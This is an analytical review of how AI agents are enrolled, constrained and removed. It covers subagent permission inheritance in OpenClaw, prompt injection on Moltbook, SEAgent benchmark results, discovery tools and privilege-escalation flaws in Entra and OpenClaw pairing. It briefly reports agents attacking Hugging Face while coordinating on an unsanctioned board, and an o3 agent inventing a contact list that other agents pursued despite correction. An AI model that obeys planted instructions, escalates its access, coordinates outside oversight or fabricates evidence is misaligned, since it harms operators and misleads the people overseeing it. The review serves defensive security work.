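A party can also misbehave under a single name, abandon it and return under a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this with players who repeatedly meet random partners. In each meeting, both do well if they cooperate, but either can gain by cheating. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but a player can get a new name at any time.

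A returning cheat looks exactly like an honest newcomer, so a community that welcomes newcomers also welcomes cheats back. Cooperation can survive if established players treat all newcomers badly for a while, an arrangement Friedman and Resnick call paying dues. They prove that in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than this one.

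Suppose a supplier's agent can gain 5,000 dollars by taking an order and not delivering. Established suppliers earn 500 dollars a week, but the marketplace caps newcomers' orders so that they earn only 100. A cheat who re-registers under a new name therefore loses 400 dollars a week. If the cap lasts 13 weeks, the cheat loses 5,200 dollars, which is more than the fraud gained, but every honest newcomer loses the same amount.

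### What the remedies cost

Supporters of open registration can accept both results and limit the value of a new name. Limits on newcomers, such as the marketplace's cap, require no identity documents or central issuer, so they suit open environments best. But they are unfair to honest newcomers and work poorly for short-lived agents. An agent that exists for ten minutes would be restricted the whole time unless it could inherit its owner's reputation, which would require the marketplace to know who the owner is.

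Charging for each identity is simpler. If a name costs c and earns an attacker a, the profit from n names is n × (a − c), so registration stops being profitable once c is at least a. But a varies between attackers. A one-dollar fee deters someone who wants a dollar's worth of free computing, but not someone who wants to rig the rating of a supplier with large contracts. A fee high enough to deter the second attacker would keep out hobbyists and small firms. Friedman and Resnick make a similar objection to entry fees.

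A quota works only if it counts something scarce. As the purchasing agent's helpers showed, a limit on each identity fails when an agent can easily get more identities. A limit on how fast a server accepts registrations protects the server from overload, but a patient attacker who registers ten clients an hour will have 87,600 after a year. A quota for each person or company would work if the service could tell one person or company from another.

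Binding every agent to a verified person supplies that missing fact and best answers both objections. A service could give all of one person's agents a single budget and a single vote, and a ban would apply to the person. This requires an issuer that everyone trusts, which open environments lack. Reid and colleagues compare the task to existing checks based on state documents, phone numbers or payment cards, and say these are not easy to scale. They point to Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates automatically, as the nearest model for an agent issuer, but nobody has built an equivalent for agents. People could also sell or lend their verified identities.

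Binding can also threaten privacy, though it doesn't have to. Friedman and Resnick describe an issuer that gives each person one irreplaceable pseudonym for a given community, using cryptography that prevents the issuer from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Because the person stays anonymous but cannot start again under a new one, a mistaken ban, or one that punishes an owner for what a hijacked agent did, would be very hard to escape.

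### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows what can happen when registration is almost free. Reid and colleagues report that the platform had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners for them. That is about 88 agents per owner. The count came from Wiz, a cloud security company that had found the platform's database exposed.

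The ratio shows that the number of accounts was a very poor guide to the number of people involved. A reader who saw a hundred agents endorse a product on Moltbook could not assume that even two people had chosen to do so. Reid and colleagues treat the figures as some evidence of identity fabrication, which seems fair.

A typical owner may have run far fewer than 88 agents, since the average could be 88 even if most owners had one agent and a few had registered tens of thousands. The figures also do not show how many accounts were active, or how many ran on a language model rather than a simple script. Having many agents does not prove bad intent, since an owner might want each one to do a different job.

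Better evidence of harm comes from a separate risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam, which Reid and colleagues cite. They found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents in posts, including 60 duplicate posts from one actor. Some of the instructions were to call particular web addresses. Registering on Moltbook gave an account no rights over other agents' files or tools, but it let the account post text that those agents could read and might obey, which was a form of access. Stricter registration would have made such posts easier to trace, but it would not have fixed another vulnerability that researchers disclosed, which let anyone edit existing posts without logging in.

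## Do limits on subagents hold in working frameworks?

Eisenach and colleagues proved that some limits on subagents hold in L3M even if an attacker hijacks the parent. But L3M is experimental, and most people run their agents on something else.

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examines how far damage could spread from one agent that an attacker already controls. It covers three open-source frameworks: OpenClaw, a very popular personal agent; Hermes, from Nous Research; and Agent Zero. In OpenClaw, subagents could inherit instructions meant only for their parent, use tools their jobs didn't require, and stop one another.

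### Three rules for spawning

In this model, one main agent is at the top and every other agent has exactly one parent, so the agents form a tree. Each child starts with a role, such as retrieval or verification, and a set of capabilities, such as creating or stopping other agents. Its memory mode determines whether it receives all, a selected part or none of its parent's memory. Session-based children hold a continuing conversation with a user or parent, while task-oriented children do one piece of work and report back.

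Cai and colleagues require a secure framework to follow three rules:

```
Termination scope:  a may stop b only if kill ∈ κ(a),
                    and a is b's parent or the main agent
Memory isolation:   m(b) ⊆ m(a), σ(a,b) or ∅, depending on b's memory mode
Resource access:    Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))
```

Here κ(a) is the set of a's capabilities and m is an agent's memory. In the second rule, a is b's parent, and σ(a,b) is the part of a's memory that a selected for b. ρ(b) is b's role, and τ gives the tools and services that a role needs.

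The resource rule can be stricter than attenuation, which compares a child's permissions only with its parent's. For example, attenuation lets a parent with command-line access give that access to any child, but the resource rule would deny it to a child that only collects quotations.

### Four weaknesses

Cai and colleagues ran OpenClaw in an isolated container with mostly default settings, but switched on its command-line tools. Users and agents communicated through a Discord chat server.

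Researchers tested memory isolation by telling the main agent to read out a particular file whenever a user typed a certain keyword. They then had it create a child agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. The child also followed the keyword instruction, although nobody had given it to the child. A malicious instruction could spread in the same way to every descendant that receives a full copy of its parent's context.

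OpenClaw also broke the resource rule, because it gave subagents every tool except those for managing sessions. A subagent with an unrelated starting task was able to run a program and set it to start again at each login. The researchers had enabled the command line, but the framework didn't withhold it from a subagent that didn't need it.

The third weakness is outdated information. A child that copies its parent's memory at 10:00 may still act on an instruction that the parent deleted at 10:05. The demonstration showed a slightly different problem: the main agent checked a shared file and recorded it as safe, a child then changed the file, and the record was not updated. This is a real fault, but any two programs that share a file can have it, and it is weaker evidence that children follow withdrawn instructions.

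Finally, one child agent stopped another when a user told it to, which violated termination scope because neither was the other's parent. A user who owned both agents might have wanted this. The danger is greater in a group chat, where a stranger who can talk to one agent might get it to stop the others.

| Weakness | OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Child inherits all of its parent's context | Demonstrated | Child receives only what the parent puts in its starting prompt |
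| Child has tools its role doesn't need | Demonstrated | Present, but harder to exploit |
| Parent and child use outdated information | Demonstrated | Present |
| Child stops a sibling | Demonstrated | Not applicable, as neither has session-based children |

All the demonstrations were on OpenClaw, and the table's entries for the other two frameworks come from comparing how they work. Hermes also asks the user to confirm commands that contain certain keywords, which helps only if the user can judge those commands. Cai and colleagues attribute the better results of Hermes and Agent Zero mainly to their smaller set of features. A later version of either that added ongoing conversations with subagents could therefore develop the same problems as OpenClaw.

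These weaknesses are worse in combination. Suppose a supplier's quotation contains a planted instruction, which enters the purchasing agent's context. Every child that copies the context receives the instruction, and any child with a command line could carry it out. The children may still have their copies after the company cleans up the purchasing agent. One of them could also stop the agent that checks orders. Restricting each child's tools would probably help most, because an inherited instruction could then do little.

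### Is the model to blame?

Cai and colleagues repeated the tests with models from five more vendors (MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI) and found the same weaknesses with all five. They conclude that the fault lies in the framework, because it decides what a child agent inherits and which tools it can call, regardless of the model used.

This is mostly right, although the model still matters. The joke-telling attack depended on the child agent obeying the rule it inherited, and another model might have ignored it. The resource-access test also required working around a vendor's guardrails. A more resistant model could make these attacks fail more often, but the company would be relying on it to refuse every time.

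The paper's demonstrations show that the framework did not prevent these failures. The paper gives no success rates, so it can't show which models resisted best or how often subagents exceed their limits in ordinary use.

### The Agent Capability Registry

Cai and colleagues propose an Agent Capability Registry as a remedy. It would control what each agent can do while it runs, which the catalogues from AWS and Microsoft do not do.

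When a parent creates a child, it registers the child's capabilities and the tools for the child's role in an entry that nobody can change afterwards. A parent can't grant anything it doesn't have itself. An enforcement component intercepts every tool call and every attempt to create or stop an agent, and blocks anything the entry doesn't allow. The joke-telling child could not run a program, whatever instructions its context contained, because its role would not include a command line.

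They state a soundness theorem for this design. If φ(b) is the set of resources registered for child b, then:

```
Access(b)  ⊆  φ(b)  =  τ(ρ(b))
```

The other part of the theorem is that a child can perform only the structural operations, such as spawning, in its registered capabilities. Both parts follow almost directly from the design, since the enforcement component permits only what is registered. They hold only if every action passes through that component. A child with a command line, for instance, might be able to bypass the framework and stop another agent's process through the operating system.

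The theorem also takes the child's role as given, and the design leaves the parent to register it. A hijacked purchasing agent could create a web reader and register it as a "buyer". Because the purchasing agent may place orders itself, the registry would accept this and then enforce the wrong role. The theorem would still be true, but a child that reads strangers' web pages could spend the company's money.

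An administrator could close this gap by fixing in advance which roles each kind of parent may assign, much as Sandhu's typed access matrix specifies which types can create which. The administrator would still not have to approve each child, but the parent could no longer assign the buyer role freely.

The rule on stopping agents also needs fixing. The registry would give b the right to stop c only if b is c's parent, but it fixes b's rights when b starts, before b has any children. Taken literally, these rules would prevent any subagent from ever gaining the right to stop its own child. The registry could instead record a general right to stop one's own children and check who the parent is at each request. The description of the enforcement component seems to allow this.

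Two further proposals deal with memory. The framework would label each part of the parent's memory by sensitivity and give the child only the parts its role permits. It would also keep a log of withdrawn information for the child to check before acting. The first proposal depends on accurate labels, which the researchers leave to future work. The second is reliable only if the framework checks the log itself, since a model might read the log and still use the withdrawn information.

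Cai and colleagues explain how these fixes would have stopped their demonstrations, but they report no working version of the registry. Its effect on attacks, speed and useful work is therefore unmeasured.

### SEAgent: a defence with measurements

SEAgent, the label-based defence from Ji and colleagues, has been tested on proper benchmarks. For each round of work, it builds a graph of the user, agents, tools and databases involved, with arrows showing where information went. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with a list of policies. Each policy describes a path through the graph, sets a condition on the labels along that path, and specifies what SEAgent does if both match. One policy, for example, blocks an unverified agent from using any tool of more than low sensitivity, even if its request passes through trusted agents first. A policy can also make SEAgent ask the user instead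 of refusing. If no policy matches, SEAgent allows the action, so its protection depends on how good the policies are.

Ji and colleagues tested it on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two benchmarks in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. They also adapted InjecAgent so that the instructions came from a poisoned reference database. They compared it with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that separates tools from one another and has a central planner.

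| Share of attacks that succeeded | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, across six categories | 7.19–46.08% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, overall | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Poisoned database read by the planner, across three categories | 49.67–80.00% | 42.98–54.55% | 0% |

(Agents with no defence have no separate planner, so their figures in the last row are for the same attacks on an ordinary agent.)

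These are strong results, but they depend on correct labels for every tool, which a language model proposed and people checked. SEAgent also gets some of its security by banning whole patterns of work. One policy forbids an agent to write or execute anything with a moderately or highly sensitive tool after reading unverified external material. The purchasing agent would violate this policy whenever it read a new supplier's quotation and placed an order, so the company would have to weaken the policy or have a person approve those orders.

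Ji and colleagues measured false alarms on a different benchmark, API-Bank, which has 214 tasks. SEAgent wrongly blocked two, which made up 5.13% of the tasks that needed at least three tools. In each case the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled as unverified, and then tried to save health data or register an appointment. The researchers suggest that a real deployment could label Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the false alarms, but it would also let through instructions planted in an article, since anyone can edit Wikipedia.

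SEAgent's effect on performance depends on whether its memory component is on. This component clears the agents' context after each round and retrieves only what the next request needs. With it off, average task times ranged from 18% shorter to 7% longer than with no defence. With it on, single-tool tasks took 5.79 seconds instead of 1.83 and used about 35% more tokens. Accuracy fell from 74.39% to 50.00% on two-tool tasks, but rose slightly on single-tool tasks and more on longer ones.

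In longer multi-agent conversations, selective memory cut token use by 32% in travel tasks and 39% in mortgage tasks. But Ji and colleagues switched off labelling and policy enforcement for these runs because the tools were simulated. The runs therefore measure the system's overhead, but not how often the policies would block legitimate work between agents.

The evidence on attacks between agents is also thin. Because no large benchmark existed for untrusted agents or confused deputies, Ji and colleagues worked through one scenario, in which a malicious web-browsing agent asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent blocked the request. This shows that the policy can work, but the 0% attack success rates in the table come from attacks on single agents.

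SEAgent's model also has no step for creating an agent, so it doesn't specify how to label a new child agent. A cautious rule would trust the child no more than its parent or anything the parent had read. Most children of a web-browsing agent would then count as unverified and lose access to sensitive tools.

### What subagents may do by default now

OpenClaw has changed since the tests by Cai and colleagues, who say they reported the problems to the affected maintainers before publishing. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*, an ordinary subagent now starts with a clean transcript unless the caller asks for a copy of the parent's conversation. A subagent attached to a chat thread still receives that copy by default. Such subagents look close to the session-based ones that inherited the keyword rule, so the thread setting is the first one to check.

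OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* describes a form of attenuation for tools. A child inherits its parent's restrictions and also loses some tools that only the main agent should use, such as the scheduler. But unless an operator sets a narrower policy, a parent that can run commands can still create a child that can run them, even if the child's job doesn't require it. The resource weakness seems to remain by default.

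An operator can also make an exception to attenuation, for example by letting a customer-facing agent with no command line hand work to a named coding agent that has one. The customer-facing agent cannot give itself this permission and, according to OpenClaw, the coding agent cannot pass it on to a third agent. This division of labour is sensible, but it recreates the confused deputy risk if an attacker hijacks the customer-facing agent and that agent can still choose what to ask for.

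Other limits have become looser. According to earlier OpenClaw documentation, subagents could not create subagents by default. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, they can now be nested five levels deep, and each agent may have five active children. One main agent could therefore have 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 active descendants, compared with five under the old depth limit and the same number of children per agent. The limit on active children does not cap the total created over time, and children have no time limit unless someone sets one.

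According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, "visible" subagents, which users can open and talk to directly, can also now use the tools for messages and sessions. OpenClaw's built-in tool bans no longer apply to them, although they did in an earlier version of its *Sub-agent tool policy*. Inherited restrictions and any that the operator has configured still apply, so operators who want a strict limit on all subagents would need to set it themselves.

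OpenClaw now requires an agent to have authority over a run before it can cancel that run through the subagent tool. This should prevent the sibling weakness on that route, though an unsandboxed child with a command line might have another route. According to OpenClaw, resetting a parent's conversation also cancels its unfinished subagents, which should reduce the problem of outdated copies. Agents still share a set of login profiles as a fallback, and no setting isolates an agent from them.

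All of this comes from documentation, which describes how OpenClaw should behave. Someone would have to repeat the four demonstrations on the current version to find out whether it behaves that way.

Other products let developers choose more of the limits or separate memory from the start. According to Anthropic, developers can limit a Claude Code subagent by narrowing its list of tools or adding rules that refuse certain actions. When a background subagent needs permission, the request appears in the user's main session with the subagent's name. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, gives each subagent on its agent platform an isolated database. The subagent has no automatic access to its parent agent's stored data, but the parent can still send it a malicious instruction.

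### Testing the limits under attack

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose checking and recording each transfer of information or authority, including delegation to a subagent. Ordinary code can check whether the subagent's permissions are a subset of its parent's without calling a model. Shah and Kathrotia implemented these checks and records in software and tested it in 240 multi-step runs with deliberately introduced faults. The records helped locate the causes of failures and revealed violations that ordinary logs missed, and the checks that needed no model added only microseconds.

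They also explain why it is risky to put limits in an agent's instructions. In research they cite, 84–96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no matching control in the software. In another test, programs that summarised long conversations kept an average of 17% of the user's constraints. If someone tells the purchasing agent to create no more than three helpers, a summary could omit that limit, and the agent could then create a fourth.

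Shah and Kathrotia note that researchers still need a unified benchmark for failures that pass through several stages. For subagents, such a benchmark could run the same tasks in each framework with either the parent or a child hijacked, and count how often a child exceeds its limits. It should score memory, tools, outdated instructions and termination separately, because a framework could do well on one and badly on another. It should also count the legitimate children that each framework blocks, since one that blocked all spawning would otherwise get a perfect score.

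A useful test needs many runs. If an attack fails in all 300 independent attempts, its true success rate is probably below about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). Even 1% may be too high, because an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The benchmark should therefore let attackers adapt to the defence and try again.

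It should also compare frameworks in which the parent chooses the child's role with frameworks in which an administrator has fixed the available roles. Suppose hijacked parents often created overpowered children in the first kind of framework but rarely in the second. Agents could then safely decide when to create children and how many, within a quota, but a person would have to decide what each kind of child may do.

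## Does central approval work in practice?

Restricting enrolment to administrators protects a company only if its agents go through those administrators and nobody else can use their power. But employees can start agents without telling anyone, and the approval system can have security flaws.

### Surveys of unknown agents

The main survey on agents that companies don't know about is *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. The Alliance ran it online in January 2026 and received 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, but the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

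The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 82% of enterprises had discovered previously unknown agents in their environments in the past year, and half of those enterprises had done so more than once. The headline of its press release gives this figure as the share of enterprises that have unknown agents, which the survey finding doesn't measure. The 82% includes any company that found an agent and registered it, even if it has no unknown agents now, and the other 18% may include companies that have many unknown agents but have never looked for them.

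In the same survey, 68% reported high confidence that they could see their agents, which the Alliance considers a contradiction because 82% had found unknown agents. If the same people answered both questions, at least half were confident and had also found unknown agents (82 + 68 − 100 = 50). Some of them were probably overconfident. Others may have been confident because they had good detection tools, which they also used to find the agents. To distinguish these groups, the survey would need to separate agents found in routine scans from those found after something went wrong.

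In the 82%, a forgotten script that reads public web pages also counts the same as a thousand agents with access to payroll. Random sampling error would be only about 4 percentage points for a survey of this size, but people who answer an online survey about agents may have more agents than most.

The press release also reports that 65% had at least one agent-related incident in the past year. The published percentages don't separate incidents involving approved agents from the rest, so they don't show that unknown agents are more dangerous.

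Other surveys cover related questions but don't replicate this one. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations had seen agents go beyond their intended scope. The survey covered 445 professionals, according to Zenity, the security company that commissioned it. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* describes a survey of 228 professionals in which most organisations had agents in core systems, but responsibility for the agents' access was divided.

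The Alliance conducted all of these surveys, so they are not independent checks on one another. Together they make it likely that unregistered agents are common in large organisations, but they don't show what share of agents is unregistered.

Vendors' anecdotes are weaker evidence. In an article sponsored by the identity security company RSA, Infosecurity Magazine reports a story from RSA's president, Jim Taylor, about a mid-sized global bank that believed it had no agents until a review found more than 4,000. Taylor told the story a week before RSA launched a product that discovers agents, and he didn't name the bank. The total also depends heavily on what the reviewers counted. If they counted every coding assistant on every computer, 2,000 employees with two assistants each would account for about 4,000 agents.

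### What discovery tools can see

Discovery tools look for agents that nobody has registered. Microsoft added one to Agent 365 in May 2026, a page called Shadow AI. *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) describes the page as a way to find and block agents on employees' computers. The page relies on Intune, Microsoft's system for managing company devices, and on Defender, its security software.

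According to Microsoft, once an administrator turns on a detection policy, Intune scans the company's Windows devices, and the page lists those on which it finds the agent. Until then the list stays empty, which someone could easily mistake for a sign that no device has the agent. After the scan, the administrator can block the agent. The block takes between 15 minutes and 8 hours to reach every device, and it covers "common ways of running it", so a determined employee may still find another way to run the agent.

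At launch the page could detect only OpenClaw. Microsoft lists 23 products that Defender's own discovery feature, also a preview, supports, including Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT's desktop app. Defender also detects the MCP servers that some of them connect to. *Agent 365 Enhanced With Granular Controls for AI Agents Running Locally* (Smith, 2026) reports that by July agents found on employees' devices were appearing in the Agent 365 registry itself, with their publisher, the number of devices and the date of the last scan.

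These tools still miss a lot, because they look for known products on computers that the company already manages. Microsoft requires that each device run Windows, be enrolled in Defender, and have Defender's antivirus in active mode. The company also needs a particular licence and can't be using one of Microsoft's national clouds.

| What is running | What a scan of employees' devices shows |
|---|---|
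| OpenClaw on an employee's own laptop | Nothing, because the company doesn't manage the laptop |
| Claude Code on a Mac | Nothing, because discovery covers only Windows |
| A home-made script that calls a model in a loop | Probably nothing, because it isn't a supported product |
| An agent inside a supplier's web application | Nothing, because it runs on the supplier's machines |
| Claude Code in 15 project folders for one user on one PC | One agent |

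Home-made scripts may be the most important gap. In the Token Security survey, unknown agents appeared most often in internal automation or scripting environments (51% of respondents). Respondents also named language-model platforms, including custom tools and plug-ins (47%), and online software with built-in automation (40%). A scan for well-known desktop products would miss many of these agents.

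Microsoft covers part of the cloud separately. Defender can find agents that developers build on Microsoft's own platforms, on Amazon Bedrock and on Google's Vertex AI. Pozin and Baroudi describe a preview feature that copies agents from AWS and Google Cloud into the Agent 365 registry once an administrator connects the accounts. Agents in accounts the administrator doesn't know about stay out of the registry, and those accounts are the most likely to hold unknown agents. RSA's Taylor likewise concedes that his company can't see all of a large network by itself, so its product combines results from several vendors' tools.

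A company can also limit what unregistered agents can do. If its databases refuse every account that isn't in the directory, an unregistered agent can still run but can't read much unless it uses an employee's login. The logs would then attribute the agent's actions to the employee, and most organisations in the Alliance's March survey couldn't clearly tell agents' actions from people's. Short-lived logins and extra checks on unusual activity would help, but they would also inconvenience employees.

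### Registered but never approved

A complete registry can still contain agents that nobody has reviewed. Microsoft's *Discover and inventory existing agents in Agent 365 Registry* explains that the registry automatically includes agents from Microsoft and from Copilot Studio. This is sensible for an inventory, but an entry doesn't show that an administrator looked at the agent. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, of which 700 were registered automatically and 250 after a review. The registry covers 95% of the agents, but people have approved only 25%.

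Agent 365 has an approval process in which an administrator examines an agent's permissions and data access before publishing or rejecting it. Pozin and Baroudi also describe two rules that act without an administrator. One deploys Microsoft's own agents automatically, and the other assigns new owners to ownerless agents, starting with those from Microsoft's Agent Builder. An agent reassigned this way has a listed owner, but that person may not have agreed to the role. A registry should therefore record whether a person or a rule approved each agent.

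AWS's approve-everything setting can cause trouble if a company uses it in a test environment, forgets it is on, and later connects that environment to real data. The agents keep their approved status.

Reviewers may also approve almost everything because they don't have time to check each agent. Infosecurity Magazine cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that a typical Global 500 company will run 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. At five minutes each, reviewing them once would take 12,500 hours, or about seven people working full time for a year. Even if the forecast is far too high, carefully reviewing every agent would be impractical.

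The same people may also have to approve what agents do. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of the organisations in the Token Security survey require human approval, 24% log the action and only 11% block it automatically. A reviewer who has to check a purchasing agent's unusual orders has less time to assess whether a second purchasing agent is needed. Blocking the clearest violations automatically would give reviewers more time for the doubtful cases.

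In the same survey, 68% of respondents said their organisations review agents' permissions at this stage, and 59% said they clearly document what agents are for. These figures are self-reported, and they don't show how often a review led anyone to refuse an agent or reduce its access.

### The Agent ID Administrator flaw

Even careful reviewers can't protect a company if someone else can use their authority, or if that authority extends further than anyone realises. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, by the identity security company Silverfort, describes a case of the second problem in Microsoft Entra. Microsoft created the role to manage agents' identities, and its documentation limited the role to agents and their blueprints, but the role's authority extended beyond them.

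Silverfort found that someone with only this role could also make themselves the owner of service principals unrelated to agents. They could then log in as those accounts and use all their permissions. Companies use service principals for automated jobs, software deployment and security tools, and some are very powerful. In a demonstration, a test user with the agent role took over an account that had Entra's Global Administrator role.

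Silverfort's explanation is that Entra builds agent identities on service principals, an older type of account. Permission to change an agent's owner seems to have applied to service principals in general, because the check didn't distinguish between the two types. Silverfort could not change the owners of application objects, the separate records that define a program, which is consistent with this explanation. In terms of Sandhu's typed access matrix, the rule specified too broad a type.

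Silverfort identified the flaw on 24 February 2026 and reported it to Microsoft on 1 March. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 26 March and had fixed it in all its clouds by 9 April. The Hacker News gives the same dates for the report and the fix. The role can no longer change the ownership of service principals that don't belong to agents.

Before the fix, even if a company followed the administrator-only view by giving the role to two trusted people and letting nobody else manage agents, anyone who hijacked either account might have gained control of the whole directory. Microsoft's documentation listed the role as privileged, but the administration pages didn't mark it that way, so companies might have assigned it with less care than it needed.

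Silverfort also looked at its customers' tenants, Microsoft's term for each customer's own directory. About 99% had at least one privileged service principal. A little over half used agent identities, and almost half of those had more than 100. An attack also required someone to hold the agent role, which Silverfort says wasn't yet in wide use, so the 99% is not the share of companies that an attacker could have exploited. The figures show only that the damage could have been serious where the role was in use. Silverfort doesn't give the number of tenants, and companies that buy identity security products may differ from those that don't.

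Any platform that adds agents to an existing directory could have a similar flaw, because the new accounts inherit rules that developers wrote for older ones. Before assigning a new agent role, an administrator should test it both on the accounts it is meant to control and on others. Silverfort also recommends alerts for ownership changes and new credentials on service principals, since both should be rare on powerful accounts.

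Programs can also have permission to enrol agents, and an agent that can run such a program may be able to enrol others through it. The company should therefore list every program that can enrol agents and everyone who can control those programs. Many programs don't need that permission. For example, a program that only compares the registry with what is running just needs to read the registry, and Smith reports that software can now read the Agent 365 inventory without a person logged in.

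### When approvers grant more than they have

OpenClaw requires a similar approval for devices. Before a new device can control an OpenClaw installation, an approver has to accept its request, which includes the permissions it wants. This is called pairing. It enrols devices and not agents, but the approver's decision is much the same. OpenClaw's rule is that the approver must already hold every permission in the request:

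```
Permissions(request)  ⊆  Permissions(approver)
```

OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.22 did not enforce this rule. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-35639* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, an approver with the right to pair devices could approve a request for broader permissions than the approver held, up to full administrator rights. The careless enrolment command in the access matrix had the same fault.

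The fix didn't cover every way of approving a device. OSV's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) describes a chat command that reached the same approval step without passing on the approver's permissions, so the step couldn't compare them with the request. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) describes the command as having "reopened" the earlier flaw. Version 2026.3.28 fixed this and a similar fault, recorded in OSV's *CVE-2026-33577* (2026), in how OpenClaw approved nodes, another kind of connected device.

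Approval also failed in other ways:

- **Automatic approval.** When a device reconnected locally, OpenClaw could silently raise its permissions from read-only to administrator, according to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-35625*.
- **The wrong permission.** OpenClaw accepted a general right to make changes where it should have required the right to pair nodes, and administrator rights for nodes that can run commands, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42426* (2026).
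- **No approval at all.** For a few versions in February, a device that nobody had approved could give itself administrator rights, although OSV's *CVE-2026-32042* (2026) indicates that an attacker first needed valid shared login details.
- **Pairing codes from ordinary users.** People who could send the agent commands in a chat, but had no right to pair devices, could issue codes that start the pairing process, according to GitLab's *GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5* (2026).

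So more than one part of OpenClaw let approvers grant more access than they had themselves. The entries don't show how often anyone exploited this. Because OpenClaw is popular and open source, researchers may have found flaws in it that remain hidden in less popular or closed products. Its maintainers describe it as an assistant under one user's control, not a service that strangers share, so a company that gives several teams access to one installation is relying on these checks more than the maintainers intended.

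OpenClaw's rule would be too strict for some companies, because someone who approves a payments agent often shouldn't be able to make payments. These companies need to limit what each approver may grant, much like an AWS permissions boundary does. Whichever rule a company chooses, the software should check it at a single point that every approval passes through. Otherwise developers could omit the check whenever they add another route to approval, such as a chat command or automatic reconnection.

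Even if central approval worked well, enrolment rules alone would not limit how agents cooperate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated on a message board that nobody had sanctioned.

### Data that would settle the question

A company can estimate how many agents it is missing by searching in two unrelated ways, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose a scan of devices finds 200 agents, a search of network logs finds 150, and 100 appear in both. If the two methods are independent, the estimated total is:

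```
200 × 150 / 100  =  300
```

Together, the searches found 250 different agents, so about 50 of the estimated 300 remain unseen. If 180 of the 300 are in the registry, the registry covers 60%. The true total is probably higher, because both searches are likely to miss agents on personal laptops. Even so, if a few dozen companies published such estimates, with the same definition of an agent and some account of what the missing agents could access, that would be better evidence than another survey about confidence.

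A company could test how well reviewers catch faulty requests by mixing harmless test requests into the queue, each with a fault that a reviewer ought to notice, such as a web reader that asks for the supplier database. If reviewers reject 12 of 20, they catch about 60%, though with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The company should repeat the test when the queue is long. It should also record how many legitimate requests the reviewers refuse and how long people wait, since employees may stop asking for approval if the process is slow.

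The enrolment authority needs a different kind of test. An outside team could try to enrol an agent without a valid approval, first from an ordinary employee's account and then from a hijacked agent's. The test should include indirect routes through programs, shared credentials and roles that apply to older types of account. A vendor could run the same test on its own platform and publish the results whenever it adds a role or a new way to approve something.

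None of this would show that central approval prevents more harm than letting agents create subagents within limits. Comparing companies could mislead, because those with the strictest approval may also have the most sensitive data. A large company could instead introduce central approval to its teams in random order over a year, while the teams still waiting worked with fixed templates and quotas. It would compare unregistered agents, excess permissions, incidents and delays in the two groups. Serious incidents are probably too rare for one company to draw firm conclusions about them, so several would have to pool their results.

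## Do quarantine and deprecation stop an agent?

Whoever controls enrolment will sometimes let in an agent they shouldn't. An administrator may approve a bad request, an attacker may hijack a subagent that was within its limits, and a service with open registration admits unknown agents by design. Every view on who should control enrolment therefore relies on someone being able to remove an agent afterwards. Vendors use words such as "quarantine" and "deprecation" for anything from hiding a catalogue entry to refusing an account's logins, so an action with one of these names may not remove the agent.

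### Four levels of removal

| What the company does | What stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the agent from discovery | People and agents can't find it by searching | Its access, its process and its existing contacts |
| Refuses it new tokens | It can't log in again or renew its access | Tokens it already holds, until they expire, and its process |
| Revokes its existing tokens | Services that check for revocation reject its requests | Access to services that don't check, and its process |
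| Halts its process | The loop stops running | Its credentials, its subagents and everything it wrote |

A suspected hijack calls for all four actions, because no single one is enough. If the company halts the purchasing agent's process but leaves its credentials valid, an attacker who copied them can keep using them from another machine. An agent whose tokens have all been revoked can still read files on its own machine and run up a bill for model calls while its process is running. Other agents may also keep sending it work if they can still find it.

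An agent's files and messages remain after it is quarantined or deprecated. Reid and colleagues describe how, in mid-2025, an AI Village agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a convincing name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. The Village eventually banned o3 after months of similar trouble, but banning an agent doesn't correct what other agents have already learned from it. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, which would also help a company find a removed agent's files.

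### Hiding an agent

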